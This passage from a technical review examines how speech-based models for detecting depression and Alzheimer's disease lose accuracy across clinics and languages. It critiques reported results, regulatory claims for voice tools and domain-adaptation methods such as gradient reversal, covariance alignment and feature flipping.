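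Some markers were higher in patients than in controls at one clinic and lower at the other. One was shimmer, a rapid variation in loudness that makes a voice sound hoarse. When participants described a negative event, shimmer averaged 14.7% for patients at both clinics, but 12.7% for controls in Aachen and 16.9% for controls in Oldenburg. Menne and colleagues attribute the reversal to different tablets, rooms and distances from the microphone.

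But different equipment should affect both groups, and only the controls' average changed. The first MFCC, a summary of the frequency spectrum, shows the same pattern. The Aachen controls may have differed from the Aachen patients in some way unrelated to depression, perhaps in how the team recorded them. That difference would also have inflated the original AUC of 0.93. Alternatively, the Oldenburg controls may have been unusual, since there were only 19 of them.

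The team nevertheless counts MFCCs among its most robust markers, because they differed between patients and controls in the combined data. Aachen supplied 71% of that data, so a strong effect there can hide a missing or reversed effect in Oldenburg. Lyberatos and colleagues also describe shimmer and similar measures as consistently related to symptoms, but voice quality was the weakest of their feature groups when used alone.

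Patients at the two clinics paused more often than controls and used a less varied vocabulary. Menne and colleagues interpret the pauses as a sign of slowing and the vocabulary as a possible sign of rumination. But much of the difference may come from patients talking for longer. They took an average of 81 seconds to describe a negative event, while controls took 31, and longer stories contain more pauses and repeat more words whoever tells them. Judging by the averages, patients made fewer pauses per second than controls, about 2.3 compared with 2.6. In the Androids interviews, by contrast, depressed speakers talked for less time than controls.

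### A cut-off can fail when the ranking survives

The BDI-II results show that a score can rank people well and still classify them poorly. With a cut-off learned in Aachen, the questionnaire missed nine of Oldenburg's 20 patients, although it classified every control correctly. The Aachen averages were 3.9 for controls and 26.4 for patients, so a sensible cut-off there lies around 15. The Oldenburg patients averaged 16.5, and many scored below 15. They still tended to score higher than the controls, which is why the AUC was 0.82.

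Bell curves with Oldenburg's published averages and spreads reproduce that AUC, and with a cut-off of 15 they give a sensitivity of 0.54, close to the reported 0.55. Lowering the cut-off to 8 would raise sensitivity to about 0.72 and still correctly classify about 98% of controls. Menne and colleagues argue that adding speech to the questionnaire gives a better balance between missed patients and false alarms, but a lower cut-off on the questionnaire alone might do the same.

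The speech model offers no such choice. Its AUC and balanced accuracy are both 0.633, which is what happens when a model gives everyone one of only two scores. Writing $a$ for sensitivity and $b$ for specificity, and counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\right] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

For this model, $(0.95 + 0.316)/2 = 0.633$. The model gives only two scores, so there is no other useful cut-off to try. A model with graded scores might have ranked the Oldenburg participants better, but we can't tell from this test.

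### What a positive result means in a clinic

About half the people in the Oldenburg test were depressed. Suppose a general practice uses the same speech model on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. It flags 95 of them. It also flags 68% of the other 900, which is 612 people, so the share of flagged people who are depressed is

$$\frac{95}{95+612} = 13\%$$

In a sample of 500 depressed and 500 healthy people, the same model would flag 475 of the depressed people and 340 of the healthy ones, so 58% of those flagged would be depressed.

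| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged people who are depressed, 50% prevalence | Flagged people who are depressed, 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model, Oldenburg | 0.95 | 0.32 | 58% | 13% |
| Wiley and colleagues' model, pregnant women | 0.64 | 0.38 | 51% | 10% |
| PHQ-9, compared with an interview | 0.85 | 0.85 | 85% | 39% |

Someone flagged by Wiley and colleagues' model, which combined speech with data about the women's neighbourhoods, is no more likely to be depressed than anyone else. The Oldenburg model is more useful for ruling out depression, since only five of the 293 people it clears in the general practice are depressed. But it sends 71% of those tested for further assessment.

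Even the 13% is uncertain, because specificity in Oldenburg could plausibly lie between 0.12 and 0.53, which corresponds to between 11% and 18%. Specificity could also be lower in ordinary practice than among research volunteers. The Aachen team excluded potential controls who had significant psychiatric or physical illnesses, or speech problems. A general practice can't exclude them, and someone who is anxious, exhausted or in pain may also speak slowly and quietly.

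### Tools offered to clinics

In the presentation *FDA Perspective*, Gupta (2025), an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says the agency had authorised only a limited number of digital diagnostic devices for mental health by November 2025. His four examples measure attention or help diagnose autism using computer tests, scored videos, questionnaires or eye-tracking, and none is a speech test. He lists lack of generalizability among the risks and asks developers to define how they will establish whether a patient really has the condition.

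Kintsugi came closest to testing how the FDA would judge a voice tool for depression. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, her slides for an FDA advisory committee, Chang described the company's software as "language-agnostic" and said it needed only 20 seconds of speech. She cited a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, with no clear result for 35% of people. At 10% prevalence, about one in four people flagged by a test with exactly 75% sensitivity and specificity would have depression.

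The FDA never ruled on Kintsugi's software. The agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes the company's application under De Novo, the route for new kinds of device, as still "upcoming". Kintsugi then closed and released its work publicly. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that the company never filed the application. Chang's closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, says the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which is easy to misread as meaning it obtained clearance.

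Wiley and colleagues independently tested the released model and found AUCs from 0.51 to 0.71, depending on the group and the questionnaire. All the speakers were recorded in the United States, so the study doesn't test the claim that the software works in any language.

The US federal rule in eCFR's *Computerized cognitive assessment aid* exempts most tools that assess thinking and memory from review before sale, provided they report a level of cognitive function and don't claim to identify a disease. The exemption doesn't cover certain tests meant to assess specific diseases. Manufacturers must state the intended population and, if they have the information, explain how they chose their cut-offs and report predictive values.

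"FDA-registered" status can therefore be very weak evidence of accuracy. Aural Analytics announced in 2022 that FDA registration strengthened the "generalizable" approach of its speech product, Speech Vitals. AccessGUDID's *Speech Vitals* (2022), an entry in the FDA's device database, lists the product as exempt and no longer in commercial distribution.

Canary Speech (2026) offers American clinicians software that analyses at least 40 seconds of conversation for signs of MCI and Alzheimer's disease. Its entry in a public registry of health AI defines the target population as people aged 50 or older, without mentioning language. Under regulatory status, the entry lists privacy, security and management certificates, none of which concerns diagnostic accuracy.

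Evidence from routine care is still limited. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025), a study by an American health company and the speech-software company Ellipsis Health, describes earlier research as mostly small pilots in highly controlled settings. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* describes a plan in Spain to record patients repeatedly during medical interviews and have clinicians rate severity instead of relying on questionnaires. These recordings could show whether a model tracks changes in a patient's illness or only recognises a type of speaker.

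A clinic can't rely on the software's scores to detect a mismatch. Wiley and colleagues report that the Kintsugi model's scores were distributed in much the same way where its AUC was 0.71 as where it was 0.51. To find out how well the model works on its own patients, a clinic needs a reliable diagnosis for at least some of them.

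## What recovers performance in a new setting

Reliable local diagnoses are expensive, so many remedies are designed to use few or none. Some need no data from the new setting. Others need unlabelled recordings from it, or recordings of a few local patients and controls whose diagnosis is known.

### With no data from the new setting

A developer can start with a model pre-trained on many languages. On the Greek speakers in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, multilingual text models scored about six points higher than English-centred ones. The benefit seems smaller for speech models. In *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection* (2026), Girish, Akhtar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on three languages and tested them on a fourth. Accuracy was 62.1% with XLS-R, pre-trained on 128 languages, and 63.7% with wav2vec 2.0, pre-trained on English. The best speech model, the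 multilingual mHuBERT-147, reached 66.4%.

When local training data is available, a multilingual model can perform worse than one built for the local language. In *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2026) tested several text models on the Italian Androids interviews. With the same audio input, accuracy was 90.4% with an Italian version of BERT and 67.9% with the multilingual XLM-R.

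Adversarial training tries to remove information that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, such as who is speaking or in which language. Tabaraei and colleagues did this with gradient reversal, which works as follows:

1. A feature extractor turns 30 seconds of audio and its transcript into a list of 1,280 numbers.
2. One classifier uses these numbers to predict depression, and another uses them to guess which training speaker is talking.
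3. The training procedure calculates both errors, $L_{\text{dep}}$ and $L_{\text{spk}}$, and how each parameter affects them.
4. The speaker classifier's parameters $\psi$ change in the direction that improves its guesses.
5. Before the speaker error reaches the extractor, a gradient reversal layer multiplies its gradient by $-\lambda$. The extractor's parameters $\theta$ therefore change in the direction that makes the guesses worse.

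With a learning rate $\eta$, the updates are

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{spk}}}{\partial \psi}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{dep}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{spk}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The speaker classifier is needed only during training. If the method works, the numbers from the extractor can still be used to distinguish depressed from healthy people but are less useful for identifying the speaker.

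Hiding a speaker's identity conflicts with detecting depression, because each training speaker has only one diagnosis. Numbers that reveal the diagnosis also rule out about half of the speakers, so training can't hide identity completely without hiding depression too. The same problem arises with languages if one language has a larger share of patients than another.

Tabaraei and colleagues tested gradient reversal on 116 interviewees, with separate speakers for training and testing. It raised accuracy by 2.5 points to 93.2%, or about three more people classified correctly, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. All the speakers came from one corpus, so the test doesn't measure transfer to a new clinic or language, and the researchers call for tests on other datasets. When Yeh and colleagues used adversarial training on the American interviews, some models did better with new speakers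 and others did worse.

### Hiding the language in Alzheimer's detection

Girish and colleagues report a much larger gain from training a model to discard information about which language is being spoken. Their system, ORBIT, combines a speech model with a text model and attaches language classifiers with gradient reversal at four points in the network. They tested it on languages absent from its training data.

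| Training languages | Accuracy without gradient reversal (%) | Accuracy with gradient reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 71.0 | 83.9 |
| Three | 74.5 | 87.0 |

The 87.0% came from the best of 20 pairings of speech and text models, but the worst still reached 82.3%, so a lucky choice of models can't explain much of the gain.

It's less clear what the system learned to ignore. Each language comes from a separate collection with its own tasks. The Spanish speakers read a text aloud, the English speakers described the Cookie Theft picture, and the Chinese recordings include word fluency tasks. A classifier can tell these languages apart by the task or the recording room, so gradient reversal may have suppressed those differences too. That would still be useful, but the 12-point gain couldn't then be credited to suppressing language differences alone.

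The scores are also averages over two test languages, so 87% could mean 87% in both, or 97% in one and 77% in the other.

The other remedies that need no target data have had weaker results. GroupDRO didn't help the weakest dementia corpus, the gain from adding evidence anchors was uncertain, and noise removal worsened transfer from Pitt to Lu.

### With unlabelled recordings

A clinic can often record local speakers long before it has diagnoses for them. Developers can use these recordings in adversarial training by replacing the speaker classifier with one that predicts whether a recording comes from the old setting or the new one.

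Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, tested domain adaptation on emotion recognition, which resembles depression screening but has more data. They transferred models between English, French, Italian and German in all 12 directions. Average recall across the emotions was about 76% on the original corpora and 42% on the new ones. Standard gradient reversal lowered recall on the new corpora by another 8.2 points on average. It helped in only two of the 12 directions, and from French to German it lowered recall by 25.6 points.

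The researchers chose all settings without using labels from the new language, as a clinic without local diagnoses would have to. Gradient reversal is sensitive to these settings, so studies that tune it on labelled test data may overstate its reliability.

A different method gained 5.0 points on average and helped in eight directions. It pushes the model towards predictions on the new recordings that are confident and spread across the classes, without using a separate classifier for the setting. The gain is small compared with the 34 points lost. Predictions are spread most evenly across two classes when half the people are flagged, so the method could cause many false alarms in a clinic where one person in ten is ill. For disease detection, Kaloga and Kodrasi tested the method only on Parkinson's recordings with added noise, not on a new language or corpus.

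Statistical alignment is simpler. The developer picks some summary statistics and trains the network until they match in the two settings. A common choice is the covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Training then adds a penalty for the difference:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}} \rVert^2$$

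Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-linguistic depression detection method based on speech data*, used covariance alignment to adapt depression detection from English interviews (DAIC-WOZ) to Mandarin recordings (MODMA). Accuracy on the Mandarin recordings was 81.1%, on average 21.9% better than models trained only on English and 4% better than other transfer methods. If the 21.9% means percentage points, the English-only models averaged about 59%, barely above the 56% reached by labelling everyone in MODMA healthy.

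This would be a large recovery, provided that training used no labels from the Mandarin test speakers, since speaker leakage can considerably inflate scores on this corpus. Part of the input was audio sampled at 1 kHz, which keeps only frequencies below 500 Hz. This removes most of the detail that distinguishes speech sounds and may make the two languages more alike, but it leaves low-frequency hum and echo. In the French autism corpus, energy below 400 Hz was enough to separate the groups fairly well, probably because of differences between the recording rooms.

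### Why alignment can't repair a reversed marker

Suppose patients average +1 on a marker and controls average −1 in the old setting, and these averages are reversed in the new one. If half the people in each setting are patients, the marker has the same distribution in both. Aligning the unlabeled data would therefore change nothing, and a model trained in the old setting would score controls in the new one as more likely than patients to have the condition.

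The same is true of covariance. If $p$ is the share of patients, $\delta$ the difference between the average patient and the average control on every marker, and $W$ the covariance within each group, then

$$C = W + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Reversing every marker replaces $\delta$ with $-\delta$, which doesn't change the covariance because $(-\delta)(-\delta)^\top = \delta\delta^\top$. If only some markers reverse, their covariance with the others does change. But a new language or task can cause similar changes for other reasons, and covariance alone can't identify which group of markers has reversed.

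Alignment can also do harm when prevalence differs. Suppose a marker averages 0 in controls and 1 in patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the model flags anyone above 0.5. The overall average is 0.5 in a training corpus with equal numbers of patients and controls, but 0.1 in a clinic where 10% of people are patients. Matching the averages would add 0.4 to the value of everyone in the clinic and raise the share of healthy people flagged from 31% to 46%, even though the marker is distributed within each group just as it was in training.

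### With a few labelled speakers

Researchers can use labels to check the direction of each marker. In *Cross-Lingual Alzheimer's Disease Speech Detection*, Wang and Wu (2026) trained a classifier on 166 English speakers from ADReSSo and applied it to Mandarin speakers from NCMMSC. The classifier used the 60 features from a HuBERT speech model that best separated the English patients from the controls.

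To adapt it, they drew five patients and five controls from a pool of labelled Mandarin speakers and compared the two groups' averages for each feature. If the difference had the opposite sign from the one in English, they multiplied that feature by −1 for all test speakers. They repeated this 500 times with new draws and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to draws that separated patients from controls well. The table shows the results for 30 other Mandarin speakers, ten of them patients.

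| Adjustment | AUC | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.510 | 70 | 30 |
| Shifting the averages to match English | 0.591 | 70 | 55 |
| Flipping reversed features | 0.871 | 80 | 90 |
| Both | 0.794 | 48 | 80 |

Flipping raised the AUC by 0.361, while shifting raised it by only 0.081. This supports the argument that alignment can't deal with reversals, although shifting averages that were estimated from ten people is a crude form of alignment. Wang and Wu suggest that errors in these estimates explain why combining the two methods did worse than flipping alone.

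The method is described as needing only five labelled speakers per class, but the 500 draws came from a pool of 70 labelled speakers and almost certainly used all of them. A feature with a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations would appear with the wrong sign about one time in five with five people per group, but only about one time in 50 with all 70 people. A clinic with ten labelled speakers could make only one draw, and the 0.871 doesn't show how well that would work.

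A classifier of the same type trained on the 70 speakers in the pool reached an AUC of 0.875, so a clinic with a similar number of labelled speakers may not need the English model. Wang and Wu count 38 patients and 32 controls in the pool, but Huang and colleagues report 26 patients and 44 controls for NCMMSC, also 70 in total. Either one of the published counts is wrong or Wang and Wu treated 12 controls as patients.

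The evidence that the features truly reverse between languages is weaker than the improvement suggests. Eleven of the 60 features had the opposite direction from English in at least 70% of draws, and Wang and Wu argue that small samples alone can't explain this. But every draw came from the same 70 people, so a chance difference in that pool would reappear in most draws. Even if none of the features were related to Alzheimer's disease in Mandarin, about six would appear to reverse this often. Another 11 features kept their English direction in at least 70% of draws, so the English direction seems to be a poor guide to the Mandarin one, and the useful information about direction came from the Mandarin labels.

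Wang and Wu suggest that Mandarin tones contribute to the reversals, but they also note that NCMMSC mixes several tasks while ADReSSo has only picture descriptions. The method failed with a standard set of acoustic measurements (AUC 0.455), so it may not work with other features.

Labelled examples can also go directly into training. *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Alzheimer's Detection From Spontaneous Speech* (Tamm, Vandenberghe and Van hamme, 2023) describes a system that used 228 English samples and eight Greek ones and came second in the ADReSS-M competition. All the teams had the same eight Greek samples, so the ranking doesn't show how much these helped. In depression screening, the contrastive method of Pattanayak and colleagues did little better than predicting that everyone was depressed, even with labels from 51 Mandarin speakers.

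### Training on several languages

A developer with enough local data can retrain the whole model. *Speech-based early depressive symptom screening using MAX-Net* reports that a depression model trained on another corpus reached an AUC of only 0.586 when applied directly to MODMA, and concludes that each new setting requires retraining. The developer then has to decide whether to add data from other languages.

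Shakeri and colleagues assembled MultiConAD, a collection of 16 dementia corpora in English, Spanish, Chinese and Greek. They trained text classifiers in three ways: on the test language alone, on all four languages, and on all four after GPT-4 translated everything into English. The table gives the best accuracy for separating Alzheimer's patients from controls. Its first column of figures is the accuracy of always choosing the larger group, calculated from the published test counts.

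| Test language | Larger group (%) | Same language (%) | All four languages (%) | Translated into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 66 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Chinese | 67 | 83 | 86 | 90 |
| Greek | 75 | 78 | 76 | 70 |
| English | 58 | 81 | 77 | 83 |

Adding other languages helped in Chinese, made no difference in Spanish, and lowered accuracy slightly in Greek and English. Most of these differences amount to only a few recordings. In Greek, none of the three approaches did much better than labelling everyone a patient, and translation did worse than that.

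Translation seems to have helped most for Chinese, but the gain probably has little to do with learning from other languages. A classifier based on word counts reached at most 70% on the original Chinese transcripts and 90% on the translations. The software may not have found the word boundaries in the Chinese text, a problem that English translations would solve. A classifier based on multilingual text embeddings, which doesn't depend on word boundaries, scored 83% on the originals and 84% on the translations.

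These tests used held-back parts of the same corpora the models were trained on, so they don't show how a multilingual model would do in a fifth language that wasn't in the training data. Shakeri and colleagues don't say whether they kept each person's recordings together when they split the data, which matters for corpora such as NCMMSC, where many people have several recordings.

### Do large language models transfer better?

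*CogBench* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared small neural networks with language models that accept audio. The comparison used ADReSSo, NCMMSC and a new Mandarin corpus, CIR-E, which contains 153 picture descriptions by 54 older people in Jiangsu, China. NCMMSC and CIR-E have three classes (Alzheimer's disease, MCI and healthy), while ADReSSo has two.

The team fine-tuned one language model, Qwen2-Audio, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training examples included explanations the model had written after being given the correct diagnosis. The table shows macro-F1.

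| Model | Training corpus | ADReSSo, English (%) | NCMMSC, Mandarin (%) | CIR-E, Mandarin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small networks | NCMMSC | not tested | 75 to 86 | 18 to 24 |
| Qwen2-Audio | none | 56 | 19 | 26 |
| Qwen2-Audio | ADReSSo | 75 | 21 | 28 |
| Qwen2-Audio | NCMMSC | 62 | 71 | 51 |

The language model, Qwen2-Audio, transferred between the two Mandarin sites much better than the small networks did. It scored 51% on CIR-E, 20 points below its score on NCMMSC. The small networks did about as well on CIR-E as a model that labels everyone as having MCI, which would score 22%.

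Model size may not explain the difference, because the language model received a transcript as well as the audio, while the small networks received only audio and had no pre-training. A fairer comparison would give a small classifier the same transcripts, or text embeddings made from them.

Fine-tuning on English raised scores on the Mandarin corpora by only about two points. This is partly because the English training data included no MCI cases. A model that never predicts MCI can score at most 57% on NCMMSC and 52% on CIR-E, even if it classifies everyone else correctly. But the actual scores, 21% and 28%, are far below those limits, so the missing class can't be the whole explanation. Training on Mandarin raised the English score from 56% to 62%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs of the untrained model.

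Feng and colleagues also tested eight language models without any fine-tuning. The best reached 66% on English when prompted to reason step by step and given a list of features that clinicians look for. None exceeded about 32% on either Mandarin corpus. These were open models with roughly three to eight billion parameters, and today's strongest models are far more capable, so they may do better. Among the errors, one model classified a healthy speaker as impaired because of a single unfinished sentence, and another classified a patient as healthy because his short, repetitive description was fluent.

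As a less demanding alternative for the small networks, the team retrained only the last layer on the new corpus. From Mandarin to English, this raised one network's score by 22 points and left the other three almost unchanged. From English to Mandarin, three of four scores fell by 11 to 21 points. However, the comparison appears to use a two-class score before retraining and a three-class score afterwards, so retraining may not have reduced performance.

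According to Feng and colleagues, the patients and controls in NCMMSC also differ in age. A method that learns from NCMMSC labels, including feature flipping, may therefore partly learn to recognise older voices.

### Matching how countries collect recordings

Better data would make some of these corrections unnecessary. Wang and Wu recommend using the same tasks in every language. Pattanayak and colleagues point out that their English and Mandarin speakers also differed in age, recording conditions and interview structure, so even a perfect method for aligning languages would not remove those differences.

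A matched protocol would use the same picture or questions, recorded instructions, devices, file format and diagnostic criteria in every country. Within each country, teams would recruit patients and controls through the same channels and record them in the same rooms. The depression study in the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands gave everyone the same app and tasks, so it already meets several of these conditions. The comparison of Icelandic, Korean and English picture descriptions does too.

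Each language also needs at least two sites. If a model loses 6 AUC points between two English-speaking clinics and 15 between English-speaking and Korean clinics with the same protocol, roughly 9 points come from language or population differences. With only one site per language, researchers can't tell how much of the 15-point loss comes from changing clinics alone.

Training a model only on recordings from one type of tablet in quiet rooms does not prepare it for cheap phones or noisy kitchens. Researchers could instead vary the devices and rooms deliberately, as long as they do so in the same way for patients and controls.

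### Checks before use

A developer should test the final model on at least one corpus that wasn't used for training or choosing settings, after checking for shared speakers. Comparing speaker IDs isn't enough, since the same person can have different IDs in two releases. The test should use the cut-off the clinic will use, because the AUC doesn't measure how many people the model flags. In Oldenburg, Menne and colleagues' speech model flagged almost every patient but also most of the controls.

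With several held-out corpora, the lowest score matters more than the average. When Shakeri and colleagues trained on all four languages and included MCI, their classifier missed 63% of the Spanish speakers with Alzheimer's disease or MCI, but only 1% of the Greek ones. The Greek figure is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier also labelled many healthy Greek speakers as patients. The lowest score should be interpreted cautiously when corpora are small, because it is partly bad luck. If a model's true AUC is 0.75 in five corpora and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate will average about 0.69.

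The developer should also run a silence-only test on new speakers, with the interviewer's speech removed too. Balanced accuracy should be close to 50%. With 50 patients and 50 controls, chance alone can produce a result from about 40% to 60%, so a small test will miss a weak clue. If the test finds a clear clue, human transcripts or new recordings are the safer choice.
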